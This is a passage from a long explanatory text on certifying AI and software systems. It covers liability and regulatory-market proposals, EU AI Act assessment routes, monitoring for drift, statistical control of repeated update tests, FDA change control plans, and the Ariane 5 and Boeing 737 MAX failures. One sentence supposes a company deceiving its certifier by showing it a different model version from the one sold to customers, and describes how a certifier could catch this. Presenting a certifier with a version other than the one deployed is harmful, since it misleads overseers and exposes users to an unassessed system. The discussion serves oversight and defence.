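The maker's own declaration may be enough for a system that controls the door of an office canteen, but for one that controls a hospital's drug storeroom, the buyer should want an outside certifier. The buyer can ask the certifier which people did the assessment, how many similar systems they have examined, and how many they turned down. In regulated fields, the law partly determines who certifies a system, and it also determines how much weight a certificate carries in court.

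### Scherer's proposal

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) proposed a public US certifier with no power to ban AI systems. Makers would apply because a certificate would reduce their liability for harm.

Under this proposal, the legislature passes a statute meant to make AI safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. The statute creates an agency of AI specialists. The agency's board defines "artificial intelligence", subject to the legislature's approval, and publishes the standards for certification. These might cover the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and the means of human control. An applicant tests its system under the agency's rules and submits the results, the complete source code and a description of every test environment. The agency's staff then run their own tests.

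If a certified system harms someone, the victim has to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. For an uncertified system, liability is strict, so the victim only has to show that the system caused the harm. Liability is also joint and several, so the victim can recover the full amount from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. That company must then seek contributions from the others. Distributors and operators therefore have a reason to examine an uncertified system before they distribute or operate it.

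Suppose a maker's terminals cause $1 million of harm a year, and the victims could prove negligence for $300,000 of it. A certificate would cut what the maker owes from $1 million to $300,000, so the maker would gain from certification at any price up to $700,000 a year. The victims would bear that $700,000 themselves. Scherer's proposal includes a public compensation fund, but it pays only people who have won their case and found that every responsible company is insolvent. The scheme's fairness to victims depends on whether certification prevents enough harm to make up for the compensation they lose, and Scherer does not estimate this.

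The agency could limit a certificate to certain settings or require certain safety procedures. It could also create a faster procedure for makers who want to use a certified system in a new context. Scherer's example is a move from self-driving road vehicles to self-flying aeroplanes, but the hazards differ so much that a short procedure seems unsuitable. Under the proposal, the agency would decide which steps an applicant may skip. New versions of a certified system would also get a streamlined review, perhaps like the one for generic drugs.

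At a hearing before the trial, a court would decide whether the system matched a certified version when the harm occurred and, if not, when it stopped matching. Suppose an installer loosens the matching threshold of a certified face-recognition terminal because nurses in masks complain of refusals, and a thief then gets into the drug storeroom. The maker would be liable only for negligence, because it acted before the change, while the installer and the hospital would face strict liability. Makers could lose this protection if they sold to distributors without a licence that forbids modification.

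A weakness of the proposal is that it exempts tests before certification from strict liability only if they take place in a closed environment, which might exclude networked computers and robots that can handle objects. IDx-DR was much more sensitive on laboratory images than in clinics, and such a rule would have discouraged the trial that revealed the difference. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, and Scherer concedes that a stricter regime, like the approval of new drugs, might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

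### Regulatory markets and legal protection

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that a public agency could develop tests as fast as companies develop AI. They also object to leaving the work to industry standards bodies, because questions such as what counts as unfair discrimination are political. Their solution divides the work in three:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
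2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve these outcomes. The government licenses those that can show that their methods work, audits them, and can suspend or revoke their licences.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.

Licensed regulators compete on price and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to keep the quality of their work above a fixed minimum. A regulator might, for example, analyse driving data from its clients' cars and demand changes when it detects risky behaviour. The government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. Countries that set different outcomes could still license the same regulator, so an international company would not need a separate one in each country.

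The scheme depends on the government measuring outcomes, which competition between regulators can make harder. At the death rate of American drivers in 2013, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. If all driverless fleets together drove a billion miles, split equally among five regulators, each regulator would have only 200 million miles, and even a record without deaths would not show that its methods met the human standard. Crashes with injuries are more frequent and would allow an earlier comparison.

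Some dangers have to be assessed before there are any outcomes to measure. In Hadfield and Clark's example, licensed companies test whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. A group of experts would judge whether each company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to such misuse. This seems reasonable, but it brings back much of what the scheme was meant to avoid, because the government again needs specialists who can evaluate technical methods. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this need. They also acknowledge that competition between regulators may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because that is too few clients to support several regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that such a regulator would oversee.

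California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI. Like Scherer's proposal, it would reward certified developers, giving them a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. This would encourage developers to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, because a certificate from any of them would bring the same protection. Developers can rely on such a defence only if an enacted statute recognises their particular certificate.

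### The EU's assessment routes

In the EU, a conformity assessment gives a provider access to the market, and the AI Act requires one before a high-risk system is sold or used. Depending on the system, the provider does the assessment itself ("internal control") or involves a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the requirements to the dates in the last column.

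| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric traits | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
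| Products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and their safety components | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery mostly follow the law of their own sector instead. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act does not require any provider to complete its conformity assessment before the dates in the table. A buyer who reads "AI Act certified" in a brochure in 2026 should therefore ask which procedure the seller means.

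The severity of possible harm does not determine who assesses a system. A program like COMPAS, used by a European corrections department, would probably need only its provider's own assessment, and so would software that rejects job applicants. The Commission may later extend the role of notified bodies to these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. When biometric systems for the police or immigration authorities need an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, a public agency, carries it out. The storeroom terminal probably falls outside the biometric group, because remote identification means identifying people without their active involvement, and a nurse has to stand in front of the terminal and look at it.

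A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation has written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the duty to comply. According to the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, a system is also presumed to meet one of the Act's data requirements, without any standard, if its provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the specific setting it is intended for. A provider with data only from Swedish hospitals would struggle to claim this for a clinic in Portugal.

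Late standards were a main reason the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. The delay matters most for biometric systems. If the relevant standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued common specifications instead, every provider of these systems will need a notified body. Providers in the second group will still assess their own systems, but without an agreed standard to assess them against.

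The supply of notified bodies is also uncertain, so it would be sensible for providers to book an assessor early. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also check the AI requirements if the authorities have confirmed their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for products take effect. Providers can find the listed standards in the Official Journal and the designated bodies in NANDO, the Commission's public database.

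Even with a notified body's certificate, the provider has to sign a declaration that the system meets the requirements, and by signing takes responsibility for compliance. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makers are strictly liable for harm from defective software whether or not they hold a certificate, unlike under Scherer's scheme.

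### When the client pays the certifier

In 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. It had approved PIP's quality system and regularly visited the factory, but PIP knew when the visits were coming and hid the evidence.

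One patient sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check a maker's business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

The PIP case shows how little a certifier could do and still meet its legal duties. It does not show that the fee caused the failure, because PIP deceived its certifier. A body that voluntarily made surprise visits and tested the gel would have had higher costs than its competitors and more annoyed clients, who were free to leave. EU law on medical devices now removes this disadvantage by requiring every notified body to audit its clients unannounced at least once every five years.

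An AI company could cheat more easily than PIP did, by giving the certifier one version of a model and customers another. To detect this, the certifier can buy the product anonymously and compare its answers with the certified version's on cases the company has not seen.

The AI Act has some safeguards against lenient certifiers. A provider may normally choose any notified body, but notified bodies must tell each other which quality systems they have refused to approve, so a rejected provider can't go to another body without it knowing about the refusal. If a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it issued can stay valid for another nine months only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

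For a small group of AI systems, the European Union does not let the provider choose its own assessor. The group includes high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but it cannot reward a lenient one with more business. This arrangement would be worth copying elsewhere, though the Commission would need enough qualified bodies to choose from.

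Public supervision can also fail, as Hadfield and Clark show with two cases. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and were largely protected from liability for wrong ratings. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, the US aviation regulator had too little money to oversee the company properly, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. The reliability of a licence or designation therefore depends on the supervisor's budget and its willingness to use its powers.

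### The voluntary market

Where no law requires an outside assessment, buyers depend on what certifiers choose to offer. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third parties were a relatively small part of this market, since companies that develop or use AI also carry out assurance. The department thought the market's contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, or growth of about 30 per cent a year, if barriers to the adoption of AI came down. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, a professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026).

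Several established certifiers now have their own AI schemes. The British Standards Institution has introduced schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). UL Solutions, an American testing company, uses a document called UL 3115 to certify products that contain AI. TÜV Austria's scheme is closest to what a hospital would need for one particular use, because it defines the application domain and uses fresh test samples.

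Germany's testing companies plan something similar. On 26 November 2026 their association, TÜV-Verband, published *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, which announced a joint certification programme that will begin regular operation in 2027. Companies will be able to show which quality and safety requirements their AI systems meet in a specific use. The three pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. In the association's own survey, 73 per cent of respondents considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. In September, TÜV-Verband called for independent testing of powerful AI models before their release. Its members sell such tests, which is a reason to look for support for the proposal from people who would not profit from it.

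A voluntary certificate can be stricter than the law, and some buyers will insist on one. But a maker that expects to fail can choose not to apply, so a buyer can infer little from a missing certificate unless most competitors have one.

### The limits of testing before release

All these arrangements depend on a certifier being able to learn enough about a system before it is in general use. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, calls certifying models as free of risk before deployment "an impossibility given the limits of laboratory testing." He argues that people discover a technology's dangers by using it widely, and that requiring such certificates would discourage the investment and experimentation needed to find them. He would rather the law punish harmful conduct, such as fraud, whatever technology the offender uses.

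Mittelsteadt is right that no laboratory can show that a model is free of risk, but a proper safety certificate claims only that a system met stated criteria in a stated application. He recommends that other agencies follow the example of the FDA's proposal for approving medical devices that continue to change, so he objects mainly to certifying models in general, and much less to certifying particular products.

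Where the right threshold is unknown, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require a staged release, in which the provider extends the system to more people step by step, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of harm. The provider would update its safety argument whenever the model, the data or the operating conditions changed. For example, a clinic could have specialists re-read the images of the first 1,000 patients examined by a retinal program. If 240 had the disease and the program detected 87 per cent of them, the specialists could catch the other 31 before those patients went home falsely reassured. The clinic would also learn how well the program worked with its own cameras and staff.

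Staged release works when early failures are small, visible and reversible. It is much less suitable for a system whose first serious failure could kill many people, or whose failures could go unnoticed for years. The certifier of such a system needs sufficient evidence before release, and should refuse the certificate if testing can't provide it.

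## Keep the certificate valid while the use stays the same

A certificate describes how a system performed in testing. Even if the system's purpose stays the same, a change in the patients, the cameras or the model can make the certificate wrong. The holder therefore has to notice when the system stops meeting its criteria and produce new evidence whenever the model changes.

### Monitoring a system in use

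The most direct check is to compare the system's answers with the true ones as the true ones become known. Some errors are discovered much sooner than others. In breast screening, a recalled woman soon has further tests, so the clinic learns about false alarms quickly, whereas a missed cancer may take months or years to appear. A nurse whom the storeroom terminal wrongly refuses will complain at once, but a stranger whom it lets in has no reason to report it. A clinic or hospital should count each type of error separately, and shouldn't take a low count as good news until enough time has passed for the errors to be discovered.

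Schweighofer and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs when true answers are slow or expensive to get. The provider keeps a sample of inputs from the certification test and regularly compares recent inputs with it. Comparing averages is not enough, because very different data sets can have the same average and spread. For images, a neural network reduces each one to a short list of features. A statistical test on each feature then checks whether the new values could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the old ones, with a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms.

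A change in the inputs doesn't always matter. If a factory starts making more red parts, and its scratch detector meets the requirement for both red and blue parts, the shift is harmless. After a drift alarm, the provider should therefore draw a sample of current cases, have experts label them, and measure the system's performance on them.

For the retinal program IDx-DR, whose trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75 per cent or less, such a check could be fairly small. In a sample of 70 patients with the disease, the program would have to detect at least 59 to rule out 75 per cent or less again at the 5 per cent level. If its true sensitivity was still 87 per cent, it would pass about 81 per cent of the time. At the trial's prevalence, a clinic would need about 290 patients to find 70 with the disease. A narrow failure would be a reason to label more cases before concluding that the program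 had got worse.

Watching inputs also can't show when the correct answer for the same input has changed. If hospitals raise their prices, a program that predicts costs from patients' medical records will predict too low, even though the records look the same as before. A certifier should therefore require a labelled sample at fixed intervals, even if no alarm has gone off.

Some developers have a language model grade a system's output so that they need fewer experts. The grader can change too, for example when its supplier updates it, so the grades may change even if the system hasn't. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that methods for separating drift in the grader from drift in the system still rest mainly on preprints. A simple precaution is to keep a set of old outputs that experts have graded and have the language model grade them again from time to time.

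### Why retraining voids the old test

If a shift has made a system worse, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data. But retraining produces a different model, and the original test result applies only to the one the certifier tested. The new model may be worse at something the old one did well, because neural networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A retinal program retrained on images from a new camera could become less accurate on images from the old camera, so the new test has to include images from both.

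Repeating the test after every update misleads in the same way as testing many requirements at once. If a developer submits ten versions in turn, each just short of the requirement, and the certifier tests each at the 5 per cent level on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is again about 40 per cent. With a new version every week, the chance would be 93 per cent within a year. The developer discards the versions that fail, so customers receive the one that passed by luck.

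Schweighofer and colleagues propose the fallback procedure, which limits the chance of any false pass across a series of updates. Before the first test, the certifier sets a total significance level, α, and gives each planned update a weight, wᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1. The certifier then tests each update at its own share of the total, α × wᵢ, and adds the level used for the previous update only if that update passed.

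With a total of 5 per cent and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three updates have shares of 2.5, 1.5 and 1 per cent. The last column of the table applies these levels to a requirement of 90 per cent accuracy and a fresh sample of 200 cases for each update.

| Update | Earlier results | Level available | Right answers needed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.5% | 189 |
| 2 | Update 1 passed | 2.5% + 1.5% = 4% | 188 |
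| 2 | Update 1 failed | 1.5% | 190 |
| 3 | Updates 1 and 2 passed | 4% + 1% = 5% | 188 |
| 3 | Update 1 failed, update 2 passed | 1.5% + 1% = 2.5% | 189 |
| 3 | Update 2 failed | 1% | 190 |

These seemingly small differences matter to the developer. An update with a true accuracy of 94 per cent has a 58 per cent chance of getting at least 188 answers right, but only a 34 per cent chance of getting at least 190. After a failure, the developer may therefore need a larger sample to give a good update a fair chance of passing. This seems reasonable, because a failure is some evidence that the developer's methods are not working.

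A stricter variant, fixed sequence testing, gives the first update a weight of 1 and all later ones a weight of 0. Each update is then tested at the full 5 per cent level until one fails, after which no later update can pass. Because one unlucky test would end the series, this variant is hard to recommend for a product that will need updates for years.

The fallback procedure has a related weakness, because the certifier must divide the 5 per cent without knowing how many updates there will be. Halving the weight each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) means that the shares never run out, but the tenth update gets only about 0.005 per cent. A certifier could start again with a new 5 per cent whenever it renews the certificate. The guarantee would then cover one certification period instead of the product's whole life, and the certifier should state this on the certificate. Schweighofer and colleagues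 describe their work on retraining as ongoing research.

### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA lets makers of medical devices get permission for updates in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device, and the agency reviews the two together. The maker can then release the updates in the plan without a new application for each. The agency set out what it expects in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 version is now the current one. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan must have three parts:

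- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often updates may occur. It also states whether the software makes the change automatically, and whether the change applies to every device or only to a particular site or patient.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria set in advance, and release the update. It also covers monitoring and the criteria for returning to an earlier version.
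- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and in general it can't change the patients or conditions the device is for. The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The software's plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts, the maker has to submit a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a program that analyses skin lesions may be extended to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to thermal images or to use by patients.

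The FDA's 2024 text recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, which prevents a gradual decline. If each update were compared only with its predecessor and allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity, ten updates could lose ten points without any of them failing. When an update misses its acceptance criteria, the maker has to record the failure and cannot release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

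That exception is sensible when, for example, a scanner broke down during the test, but a maker that looks hard enough for an excuse may find one. The FDA also asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but doesn't prescribe a method. A maker could strengthen its plan by writing the fallback procedure into the protocol and collecting new cases for each test.

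A real example is Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve under its plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to check that the new version was not inferior to the old one in particular patient groups.

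Once the FDA authorises a plan, the maker has to follow it exactly. The guidance is not binding, but a device changed in breach of its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines.

Few devices have a plan, though the counts disagree. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 devices in 2024 alone (16.7 per cent), and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 30 among 295 in 2025 (10 per cent). The last two counts total 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have used different lists or definitions. The share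 has not obviously risen since. In Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 12 of 86 authorisations mentioned a plan (14 per cent). On any of these counts, at least five in six devices had no plan, and a significant change to a device without one generally needs a new application.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer keeps using the system. But for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define these changes. A provider that writes only "regular retraining to improve performance" is taking a legal risk, and would do better to describe each change in as much detail as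 the FDA expects.

### Expiry, incidents and withdrawal

Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most five years if the AI is part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device, and for at most four years if it belongs to one of the listed high-risk uses, such as biometrics. At the provider's request, the notified body can extend the certificate by up to the same length after reassessing the system. A provider that releases a version every month would make 48 updates in four years, so reassessment at expiry can only supplement the checks made in between.

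Many high-risk systems will have no certificate to expire. A provider that assesses its own recruitment software, for example, signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep up to date "as appropriate" and make available to the authorities for ten years. The provider does not have to repeat the assessment after a fixed period if it makes no substantial modification. A buyer can fill this gap with a contract that requires a new test every year or two.

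Providers also have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

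Such reports are useful for sudden failures but poor at revealing a slow decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it reaches the market, criticizes the FDA's database of adverse events on these grounds, because a gradual loss of performance is not a reportable event. Suppose a retinal program's sensitivity falls from 87 to 80 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, 240 of whom have the disease, it now misses 48 cases instead of 31. Each of the 17 additional misses looks like the misses expected at certification, so nobody would have a particular incident to report, and only someone who measures the program's sensitivity would see the decline.

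If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the notified body sets. The response must be proportionate, and the notified body must give its reasons. The provider can appeal. The notified body must also inform the national authority that supervises it and, if it suspends or withdraws the certificate, the other notified bodies.

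Hospitals and other deployers are not on that list. A copy of a withdrawn certificate looks the same as a valid one, so deployers should check its status with the issuing body, and preferably require the provider by contract to tell them about any change. Withdrawing a certificate also doesn't switch off systems already in use. That requires a recall, which the Act defines as a measure to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled.

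### Urgent fixes and continuous certification

Rules that protect the evidence can delay a repair. If someone discovers that a particular sticker makes a car's software ignore stop signs, every day spent testing the fix leaves people exposed to the fault. The FDA took a median of 142 days to clear an AI device in 2025, according to Innolitics. Not every fix needs a new clearance, but a maker could wait months if its fix does need one and its plan doesn't cover it. But a rushed update can do more harm than the fault it repairs, as the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed.

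A certifier can reduce this conflict by agreeing on emergency measures in advance. Restricting the use is often the safest measure because it leaves the tested model unchanged. For example, the certifier could require a human driver to take over on certain roads. Returning to an earlier certified version also keeps the test evidence valid, but helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault. If the model itself has to change, the provider could run a short test before release, start with a small number of users, and complete the full test while they use the new version. The certificate should list the new version as provisional until the full test is complete.

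In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that developers who release new models every week can't work with a certification process that takes years, and proposes rebuilding the safety case automatically with each release. Every data set, model and tool carries machine-readable statements about its safety. Each statement records the property, the metric, the value, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested, so nobody can attach it to a modified file unnoticed. Rules combine these statements into a safety case for the whole system, and the software blocks any release that breaks the safety policy. Zhao tried this on a prototype that combined a language model with document search.

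The rules for combining models are the weakest part. In one example, two models withstand 80 and 60 per cent of attacks, and a "conservative" rule assigns the pair the lower figure. But if the models fail on different inputs, both are right in only 40 per cent of cases, and the pair's performance depends on how it settles disagreements. Testing the combined system would be safer than calculating its robustness from the parts. An automatic gate that tests every release may run hundreds of tests a year, so it also needs a correction for repeated testing.

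*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate. Each certificate would cover one deployment in one jurisdiction and include an expiry date, any conditions and a digital signature. The certifier would score the deployment on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and refuse authorisation if any score was below its threshold. The certifier could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a drift in the model or a change in the law. A hospital's software could check the certificate's current status before using the system, much as a web browser checks a website's certificate.

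This would solve the problem of the outdated copy, and a hospital could adopt it without the scoring system. A signature proves who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't improve the underlying test. Automatic revocation also needs a safe fallback. If a certificate lapses at night and the software monitoring intensive-care patients stops, the hospital needs enough nurses to take over.

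## What went wrong when existing systems met new conditions

A certificate that is sound for a system's original use can be worthless for a new one. In the four cases below, people reused something that had worked elsewhere, or that they believed had, and at least one assumption behind it no longer held. The first two, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX, involved not AI but conventional software, in which programmers write every rule. They are useful here because investigators could trace the causes through code, documents and flight recordings in detail that is rarely possible with a trained model. The other two are medical programs that learned from data.

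### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed rocket, veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The explosion destroyed its payload and scattered debris over about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna near the launch site in French Guiana. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to software from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

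The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's angle and movement so that the main computer can steer. One part of it aligned the instruments before launch and had no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a short hold without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

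The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose the number had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4. An engineer could reasonably have called that a large safety margin, since it is less than a third of the limit. If the number grew in proportion to the velocity, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, and the conversion would have failed.

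When the conversion failed, the computer in the inertial reference system shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is a good remedy. But the backup ran the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The force of the air tore the rocket apart.

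The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. The judgement was correct for Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements.

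A ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's predicted flight would have exposed the fault. The supplier had tested the equipment rigorously for other conditions, some of them harsher than Ariane 5 would produce, but not for this trajectory. The project team simulated the complete flight many times, but with software in place of the two inertial units. In 1992 the team had dropped a plan to include the real units, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical reasons for this decision, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. When investigators later ran the software with the real trajectory, it failed in the same way.

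Ariane 4's good record came from flights on which this fault could not occur, so another hundred successful launches would have improved the record without making Ariane 5 any safer. The inquiry board wanted the specification of every critical device to state the limits within which it works. With such a statement, an engineer could have checked on paper whether Ariane 5's planned flight would exceed the highest permitted horizontal velocity.

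### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) traces how the program changed during development.

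Boeing had fitted larger engines to an existing design, further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was originally meant for high speeds and for manoeuvres rare on airline flights, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly close to a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

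There was a reason for the larger limit, because a tail has less effect at low speed and must move further. But the old limit had also protected slow pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, so if both versions moved it at this rate, a single unintended activation would have gone this far before the pilot stopped it:

| Pilot's delay | With the 0.6-degree limit | With the 2.5-degree limit |
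|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing's documents gave about four seconds as a typical reaction time. But in 2012, before the redesign, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The original assessment therefore already had a weakness that a reassessment might have exposed.

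Boeing did not properly reassess MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, examined the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), records that the safety assessments "were not consistently updated" as MCAS changed, and that the design reused data and assumptions from a previous aircraft configuration without enough analysis of whether they still applied.

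Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out the most rigorous failure analyses. Its pilots had tested an activation in the simulator that moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, but not one that moved it by 2.5. They had discussed repeated activations and considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that a pilot would fully undo each movement before the next.

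On the Indonesian flight, a sensor that mechanics had recently installed read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the crew dealt with several other alarms. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. In a later summary of its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed three features of MCAS first among the safety issues: its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser.

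Accounts differ somewhat on who knew of the redesign. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA many times, and that FAA staff had seen the extended version during test flights. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes a government inspector general's finding that Boeing had submitted no documents detailing the change. These accounts are compatible because, according to the inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers, who had to judge whether the aircraft's safety assessment was still valid, did not. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but the technical panel independently reached the same conclusion about the outdated assessments.

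Boeing could have found the danger by repeating the simulator test with the new limit, a faulty sensor and several activations in a row. In June 2016 an engineer did ask whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety or certification issue. A colleague replied that it wasn't a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up badly out of trim, as happened in both crashes. Boeing also had a safer design to compare with, an earlier version of MCAS for a military tanker that used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

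The certification rules also did not force a reassessment. The technical panel found that the FAA had followed its procedure for modified aircraft, which focuses on the changed parts and can miss how several changes work together. In a draft review after the first crash, FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no breach of the rules.

### The Epic sepsis model

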